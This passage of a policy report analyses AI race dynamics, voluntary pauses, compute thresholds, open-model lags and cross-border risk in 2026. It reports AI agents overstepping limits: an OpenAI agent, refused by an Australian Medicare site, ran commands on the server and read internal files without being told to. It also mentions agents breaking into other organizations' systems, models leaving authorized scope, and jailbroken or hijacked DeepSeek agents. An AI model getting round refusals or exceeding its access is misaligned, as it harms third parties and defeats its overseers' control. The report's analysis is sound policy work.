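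The fifth row shows roughly what perfect liability between the developers would achieve. It would more than halve the risk, but the prize for arriving early would still give developers a reason to rush. Liability and competition policy could also have opposite effects on risk, since the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers and 81% with four. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to encourage competition would make this particular danger worse.

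Gan's most surprising result is that if every developer published all its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. The model also treats catastrophe as a result of misalignment, so it leaves out criminals who might use the published findings.

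### Which numbers are assumptions

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing on capability research and chose κ so that the model reproduced that figure. He also assumed that danger rises with capability, placing three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability scale. The model therefore calculates how much difference a common rule would make if danger rose with capability and catastrophe were likely, but it is not evidence for either.

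A lower starting danger shrinks the difference but doesn't remove it. When Gan sets the probability for a full-speed race at 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. A racing developer's hurdle is then about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, down from 33 times. Below a starting probability of about 12%, no value of κ makes the developers race as fast as he assumed.

The benefit of waiting is also an assumption. Gan set the rate of safety learning so that a 12-month pause would cut the 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgment about a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and developers would not slow down with or without a common rule.

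In the main scenario, Gan also assumes that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge however capable the models are. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that stronger models can speed up this research. If they do, a month of delay early in the takeoff period would be worth less than Gan assumes, and a month near the end might be worth more. A rule that slowed everything equally could waste some of the available time.

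The common rule in the model is also extreme, because it leaves capability research only 0.06% of computing, which almost stops it. A rule limited to one year of delay, which governments might find easier to accept, would achieve about two fifths of the reduction. The common rule also maximizes only what the developers stand to gain. It leaves out everyone else's losses, which would justify going more slowly, and the benefits customers get from better AI, which would justify going faster.

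### A rival in another country

A national government can impose a common rule on the developers in its own country. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country whose AI programme is six months behind and continues at full speed. If the leading country's developers adopted the 0.06% pace, the second country would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

Suppose the leader refuses to let that happen. The slowest constant pace that keeps it ahead leaves a 72% probability of a catastrophe originating in either country, barely better than the 80% if both race. But the slowest pace isn't the leader's best choice:

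| What the countries do | Probability of catastrophe, both countries together |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Leader takes the slowest constant pace that keeps its lead (0.85% of computing on capability) | 72% |
| Leader takes the constant pace with the lowest risk, at ordinary safety spending (2.5%) | 57% |
| Leader spends 5% on capability and 25% on safety | 41% |
| Leader alone pauses capability research for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% |
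| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

Going very slowly is a poor strategy for the leader because it gives the follower time to reach dangerous levels of capability, and Gan assumes the follower learns about safety only half as fast. Some domestic rules even raise global risk. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own developers, but it slows them late in the period, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. In Gan's example, global risk rises from 80% to 97%.

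The table weakens the case for a global framework in one respect, since for the first 12 months a pause by the leader alone does almost as well as a pause by both countries. After that, an agreement becomes much more valuable, because the follower would overtake a leader that was still pausing alone.

All these figures assume that the danger in both countries ends when one of them completes the takeoff period, perhaps because its AI can then protect everyone. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it also completes the period, the probability of catastrophe is still 79% after a 24-month pause by both countries. The agreement would then also have to cover what happens after the pause.

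Gan also asks whether such an agreement would last. In his example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and nobody responds in time, and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating has no advantage once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

That chance is harder to maintain as the pause goes on. Both countries keep installing chips, so a secret programme could catch the paused leader in 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, but in only 5.7 months if it began two years later. Inspectors have less time to find it, so monitoring has to become more intensive. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement from starting.

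Those payoffs are invented and assume much lower risks than the takeoff scenario. With the scenario's own risks, the agreement holds only from about the sixth month to the tenth. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a violation, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. Great danger can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce, even though it also makes the agreement more valuable.

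### Slowing down without a regulator

In Gan's model of racing developers, a voluntary promise to go slowly doesn't hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. But the developers in this model choose one research share for the whole period and can't punish a rival that breaks its promise. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other.

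Safety in their model advances at a fixed speed, g, which is a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. Nothing goes wrong while the more advanced firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Above it, both firms face a disaster that would end all their future profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed and falls at rate β as its rival's does. What happens depends on the effective hazard, a single disaster rate that summarizes the danger of racing:

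| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no lasting slowdown |
| Between the two limits | Racing or a joint slowdown, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | A joint slowdown, while permanent racing is no longer stable |

An example with invented numbers shows where these limits come from. Suppose full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit grows an extra 5% a year. If racing brings a disaster risk above 5% a year, both would prefer to slow down together. But a firm that expects its rival to race gives up 10% a year by slowing alone, so it keeps racing until the risk exceeds 10%.

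High enough danger can make profit-seeking firms slow down without a regulator. But a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, which would alarm most governments, is far too low to stop the race in this example. The firms also respond only to the loss of their own profits, so an accident that injured strangers but left the company in business would give them much less reason to slow down.

The leader also keeps racing if capability is already far above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up takes too long, even when the firms could have sustained a slowdown from an earlier point. The model has only two firms, but Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier. With more firms, each would have more rivals to watch and more reason to doubt that all of them were holding back.

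Secrecy makes restraint harder when danger is moderate. Suppose rivals see a firm's capability only when it deploys a model, after a lag of L. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of L · (1 − g) before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at moderate danger, a joint slowdown survives only if the lag is short enough. At low danger it fails whatever the lag, and at high danger it can survive any lag. They suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. That would help with rivals under the same government, but an American evaluator probably couldn't get such access to a Chinese company.

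### What people did in an experimental race

All these models assume that developers calculate their advantage correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar situation. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

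In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

Unsafe development carried a risk only for a player who won or tied. The more often that player had chosen unsafe development, the greater the chance of a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. For someone who had chosen it every time, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The expected earnings below follow from the rules for a race of average length, nine rounds:

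| Maximum chance of a setback | Each player's earnings if both are always safe | Each player's earnings if both are always unsafe | Actual share of unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 56% |

Players chose unsafe development more than half the time, even where they could lose nearly everything. This could be a reasonable choice, because playing unsafe once in nine rounds was enough to beat a rival who always played safe, and carried only a 10% chance of a setback in the riskiest group. But when both players reasoned this way, they missed out on the safe outcome that would have paid them well.

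Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would be more careful at a 90% maximum risk than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group later, and people in it took more risks than those in the other two groups.

The paper's title refers to the effect of falling behind, but it overstates the evidence for that effect, which comes from an unplanned analysis. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, the one behind was more likely to choose unsafe development next. This result was statistically significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

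A rival's behaviour was a better predictor. After a rival's unsafe choice, a player who had just chosen safe development had almost twice the odds of choosing unsafe development. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads because people copy it or defend themselves against it, although the analysis can't prove that one choice caused the next.

The experiment doesn't show that competition itself makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group working alone. The setback also hurt only the person who took the risk, so the experiment leaves out the shared danger that the models of racing depend on. People playing for a few pounds may behave differently from executives whose boards, lawyers and engineers can object.

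### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's conduct early in the year matched the racing models. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February, dropped that promise for cases where Anthropic lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

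The change makes commercial sense for a company that expects its rivals to continue, but the public still loses some protection. In Gan's main scenario, restraint by one of three developers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, even though its rivals keep racing. Jensen and colleagues' results on subsidies show that strengthening a slightly more careful competitor can reduce safety overall, which weakens the argument that a company can do more good by staying at the front.

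A simple racing model would not have predicted the summer. After their agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work:

| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
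| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, with no end date |

The August details come from Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the September pause. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it would resume that training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra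 because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Developers do sometimes slow down when no rule requires it. But the August pauses lasted weeks, whereas Gan's common rule would add more than four years. The pauses also followed visible failures. A company whose agents have just attacked another business faces lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, so it bears much of the danger itself. Developers face much less of that pressure over a risk that hasn't yet caused visible harm.

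The pauses are also a poor test of how rivals respond to restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with incidents in the same months, so each may have stopped for its own reasons. Testing whether one company's slowdown encourages others to slow down or to overtake it would require a case in which only one company had a reason to stop.

Some people inside the industry have asked for a slowdown that doesn't depend on accidents. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower capability growth so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. Critics replied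 that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and that Altman promised OpenAI would match it. The companies thus accepted outside evaluators, who would do little to reduce their lead, without an agreement, but left the pace of progress to be set by one. Developers would behave this way if they wanted a slower race but didn't trust one another to keep to it.

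The evaluators would not limit how fast companies develop AI, but they could still make an agreement easier to reach. They would shorten the time in which a company could race undetected, and a joint slowdown depends on this when the danger is moderate.

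## How gaps in the rules spread risk across developers, countries and victims

The companies that paused work or promised to admit evaluators in 2026 were American, and each acted only for itself. Their promises did not bind a developer in Hangzhou or someone running a downloaded model at home, and the people whose computers an escaped agent might enter had no say in them.

Gaps in the rules can separate the people who create a risk from the people who bear it in three ways. Companies may move risky work to places with laxer rules, AI capabilities may spread to people whom no rules cover, or a system may stay in one country, where it is legal, and cause harm in another. If we find evidence that one of these happens, we can infer little from it about the other two. To blame a gap for a harm, we also need some reason to think the missing rule would have reduced that harm.

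### Which developers the laws cover

The EU and the two American states with frontier laws all use training computation to decide which models to regulate, and the states also look at the company's revenue:

| Law | Training computation | Company size | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | Above 10^25 operations | No minimum | Developers of models trained with less, unless the European Commission designates them, and developers that don't offer their models in the EU |
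| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models trained with less, while smaller companies above the computation threshold have only lighter duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Above $500 million in annual revenue | The same developers, and everyone until 1 January 2027 |

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American ones, so it covers more models. It applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based. But the Act exempts military uses, and it doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when several of the 2026 break-ins happened.

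China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose findings appear in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. China's national safety framework does list dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators or hide their abilities, but it imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capability. In the United States, the White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models. The scheme has reportedly left out open-source models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

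### Why a fixed threshold catches less each year

The relationship between training computation and capability changes as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a model trained with T operations can do what would have taken

T · g^t

operations when the law was adopted. If g is 3, which is an illustrative figure, then after three years a model just under the EU threshold can do what once took 2.7 × 10^26 operations. That is above even the Californian threshold. To keep catching the same capability, legislators would have to lower the number threefold every year.

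The research organization Epoch AI publishes estimates of training computation alongside a capability index that combines many tests into one score. The last two columns below compare those estimates with the legal thresholds:

| Model | Release | Training operations | Capability score | Above the EU threshold? | Above the Californian threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
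| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth as much training computation as GPT-4 and scored 20 points higher, yet only GPT-4 exceeds the EU's computation threshold. Kimi K2.5 did about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the computation. Epoch calls its computation estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap for the last four models. But no plausible correction would change the fact that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher than GPT-4 with less computation.

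The problem is worse when developers copy models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new model's training computation total doesn't include the computation used to train the stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. If the accusation is correct, some of a regulated American model's capability ended up in models that face fewer rules.

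A fixed threshold still covers the leading models, since they also use more computation with each generation. The gap therefore matters more for some dangers than for others. A model that escapes human control is most likely to be one of the strongest, so the thresholds should cover it. But a criminal needs only a model that is good enough for the crime, and each year more such models fall below the threshold.

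The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model on other grounds, and California officials must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. But someone has to notice a model before the Commission can designate it, and by then anyone may have downloaded it.

### Careful and careless developers

If rules explained safety practice, companies under the same law should resemble one another. The best comparison across companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, information sharing and plans for controlling very powerful systems. They used public documents, test results and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June. The scores work like American school grades, where 4 is an A and 0 is a fail:

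| Company | Home | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | US (parent company) | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one grade. Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two full grades apart, so companies in the same country can differ more than the two countries do on average.

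Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which has the strictest law. Having rules in place had not been enough to make the company publish a safety plan. This doesn't show that European regulation fails, because the panel stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could start fining developers of frontier models.

Signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice isn't a good guide either. When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed the whole code, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused. No Chinese developer was on the list. Yet Meta scored higher in the index than Mistral and xAI. A company that refuses to sign is still subject to the AI Act and has to find its own way of showing that it complies.

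The index is biased towards published documents, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little will get a poor grade. The Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, is also an advocacy group that wants to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The institute attributes the three Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment, since none of them has published a safety framework of its own. Their low scores and China's rules are therefore not fully separate pieces of evidence.

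SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of those 31 had results available by launch. The companies may have run tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its findings don't show whether Chinese companies disclose less.

Direct tests of the models are more informative. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluated three DeepSeek models in 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely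 as American models to follow malicious instructions that testers planted to divert them from their task.

These models are now old, and the agency had a political reason to look for faults, since the Commerce Secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A gap of 94% to 8% is still hard to dismiss. But law may not have caused it, because in September 2025 no American law in force required a model to refuse such requests, and SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026. The American companies had trained their models to refuse because of their customers, their reputations or their own convictions.

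More recent results are similar. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Moonshot AI's new model was well behind the strongest American models, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison covers only capability.

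### How long defenders have

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, rules on access lose most of their force, because users can remove the safeguards and no company can close their accounts. The time between a closed model and an equally capable open one is therefore roughly the time for which rules on closed models can keep an ability out of general circulation. Estimates vary:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
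|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, overall capability | about 8 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The two ends of AISI's range come from different kinds of test. On short, narrow tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the October estimate, which is for the newer GLM-5.3.

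The choice of test explains much of the disagreement about overall capability. When CAISI (2026) included tests that aren't public, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it matched models that were two months old. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, similarly finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the average gap of four months is probably an underestimate. Defenders planning for the worst should perhaps still assume a gap of four months.

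Kimi K3's results help check these estimates. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. This was slightly better than Opus 4.6, which is about five months older.

Suppose open models match a closed model four months after its release. If the closed model finds a flaw in a program after one month, and the program's developers take the usual 90 days to repair it, the four months end before any user has installed the repair. With a lag of seven months, users would have about three months to install it. If developers repair the flaw within 30 days, Anthropic's planned deadline for serious flaws, users have two months even with the four-month lag. Faster repair therefore gives users nearly as much time as a rule that delays open models by the same number of weeks, and it doesn't require any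 foreign government to agree.

Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Finished repairs now need to reach people's computers quickly too. Open-source projects are poorly equipped to do this because of their backlog of unrepaired flaws.

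AISI warns that a shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents in July, counters that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organization SaferAI, replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both can be right, because Hugging Face has staff who can set up a defence overnight and most hospitals don't.

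There is some evidence that criminals use these models. NDTV Profit cites a Forbes report about a Chinese-speaking hacker who used AI agents to attack as many as 100 organizations. The agents ran on DeepSeek and Kimi, which are open models, and on an older version of Claude, which is closed. A rule against open models might only have led the hacker to use Claude more.

A national law can do less about this than about the other two ways in which gaps spread risk. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so an American ban on publishing parameters would leave them all available. A rule that also applied to China would lengthen the lag, at least for future models. But it would also have left Hugging Face without the model it used to defend itself, unless American companies had given defenders access to theirs.

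### The Medicare portal

The third way risk spreads doesn't require a lax jurisdiction or a copied model. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching public medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. The agent then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

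The site refused some of the agent's requests. The agent then found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Nobody had told it to break in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

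The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor. He also called the agent's contact with three other Australian sites entirely normal, though the later documents mention its failed attempt to access non-public data at one of them.

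The delay is more troubling than the damage:

| Period in 2026 (Australian dates) | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government appears to have noticed the break-in |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had a record of it but did not tell Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The agency that runs Medicare had the warning, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber officials did not |
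| 19 to 24 September | 5 days | The government knew, but the public did not |

OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI sent its warning at 2:42 a.m. to an address the public can use to report security problems. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. In the released messages, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government was ready.

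A duty to report would have shortened the second period. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the same deadline here would have brought the warning forward by two weeks, to 27 August. But SB 53's reporting duty mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in at a foreign statistics website doesn't seem to qualify. Even if it did, the law would have required OpenAI to tell a Californian emergency office, not Australia.

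No reporting rule could have shortened the first 54 days, because neither OpenAI nor Australia had noticed the intrusion. Detecting it sooner would have required better monitoring by one of them. In July the Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a system is used broadly within the company. Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion. The portal was old, and the responsible minister has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

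The speed of disclosure seems to have depended mainly on whether anyone was looking. The other cases of 2026 don't support the explanation that OpenAI was slow because the victim was foreign. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack quickly, but only after the victim had made it public, and Anthropic took months to find its own break-ins.

The border did limit what the victim could do afterwards. Australia could investigate, complain to Sam Altman and set up a taskforce, but it couldn't inspect OpenAI's training runs or order the company to monitor them. The government has said it plans an AI safety law for 2027, but it will be hard to apply to an experiment on an American company's computers unless the company's access to the Australian market depends on compliance.

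### Risk without a vote

Like Australia, nearly all countries lack a frontier developer, and their citizens can't vote for the governments that regulate the existing developers. The argument that this leaves them carrying too much risk applies the economics of externalities. A small calculation shows how far that argument holds.

Suppose that a safety measure costs American companies $1 billion a year and prevents expected harm worth B to the whole world. If the harm is spread in proportion to economic output, about a quarter of it would fall on the United States. A government that counted only its own citizens' losses would require the measure if

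B / 4 > $1 billion

If B is $3 billion, Americans would avoid $750 million of harm but pay $1 billion, so their government would refuse. The rest of the world would lose $2.25 billion in protection and have no say in the decision. If B is $10 billion, Americans alone would avoid $2.5 billion of harm, which would give their government enough reason to act even if it ignored everyone else.

So counting only domestic benefits changes a government's decision only when the worldwide benefit is between one and four times the cost. This range is surprisingly narrow and excludes the largest catastrophes. A disaster that killed a large share of humanity would kill Americans too, so a government that ignores such a risk is failing its own voters as well as foreigners. The argument is stronger for medium-sized harm that mostly happens elsewhere, such as break-ins at poorly defended public systems in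 other countries. If only 5% of the harm fell on the United States, the range would extend to 20 times the cost.

People in these countries also benefit from AI they didn't pay to develop, and they can lose access to it without having a say, as they did when Washington closed Claude Fable 5. A country without a frontier developer may therefore want a voice to get more access rather than more safety, and governments' priorities in the UN consultations suggest this.

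Countries also have some control over the risk. Australia could have replaced the old portal before an agent found its flaw, which a human hacker could also have used. This doesn't excuse OpenAI, but it means a country can reduce its share of the harm without anyone's permission. Poorer countries will find that harder, which the model doesn't account for because it divides harm according to output.

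### Do strict rules push risky work abroad?

There is very little evidence on whether companies will move to escape regulation, although the fear that they will comes up in almost every debate about AI law. No frontier developer is known to have moved its training to another country to avoid a safety rule, and the rules are too recent for anyone to have measured smaller shifts.

Economists have had much longer to study pollution than AI. The US Clean Air Act sets stricter rules for factories in counties where the air is dirtier than the national standard, so two similar companies could face different rules because of where their factories were. Rema Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used this difference to study American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. She found that the stricter rules caused regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign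 output by 9%. The companies didn't especially favour developing countries when they expanded abroad.

The effect is real but modest. A company that made $1 billion of goods abroad would have made about $90 million more. Hanna measured investment and output, not how much pollution moved with them.

Even a small shift of risk to another country can be serious for the people there. In 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air by 90%. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that the air near the affected American plants became much cleaner, while exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly and Mexican recycling plants increased production. Babies born within two miles of the Mexican plants were less healthy than before, compared with babies born slightly further away. The American rule shifted some of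 the harm to Mexican families, who had no influence over it.

How well the pollution comparison applies to AI depends on what a rule covers. The Clean Air Act regulates factories in the United States, so a company can avoid it by producing abroad and importing the goods. The EU's duties apply to models offered in Europe, so a developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would escape them only if it gave up its European customers. A law on internal testing would be closer to the pollution case, because it would apply where the work is done.

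Training is harder to move abroad than a battery recycling plant, because training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, and most of the computing power in such centres is in the United States. But a finished model is a file that a company can run in any country with enough chips, so it can be moved much faster than a plant.

The most important difference between lead recycling and AI is who gets hurt. When lead recycling moved to Mexico, the air around the American plants improved. If a careless AI laboratory moves abroad, its agents can still attack computers in the country it left. A strict country may therefore lose the industry but still face the risk, which gives it a better reason to want a common rule for AI than for lead.

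### What missing rules have caused so far

Nobody has the data for a fair comparison of accidents under strict and lax rules. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviews Chinese laboratories' technical papers for signs of trouble. The papers describe agents that used network connections their sandboxes allowed and sometimes crashed the company's own systems. None reports an agent causing an incident on somebody else's systems, while OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported several. Chinese agents may be better behaved or less capable, or their incidents may not have been disclosed to the public. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and the United States has no comprehensive federal rule that guarantees public disclosure either.

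Companies may also disclose less under a government's influence. Z.ai used to keep a public list of the software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but Colville reports that the company has taken it down and will publish future findings through state databases. A country may therefore have more known incidents simply because its companies disclose more of them.

The evidence is strongest where the absence of a rule had a direct effect. Models below the thresholds legally avoid duties that apply to weaker models above them, and no law required OpenAI to warn Australia during the 29 days after it recorded the break-in. Open models are available everywhere because publishing them was legal where their developers worked, though how much additional crime this has caused is unknown. Chinese companies' low grades and the ease of misusing DeepSeek's older models coincide with weaker rules on frontier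 risk, but American companies differed just as much from one another before any such rule applied to them.
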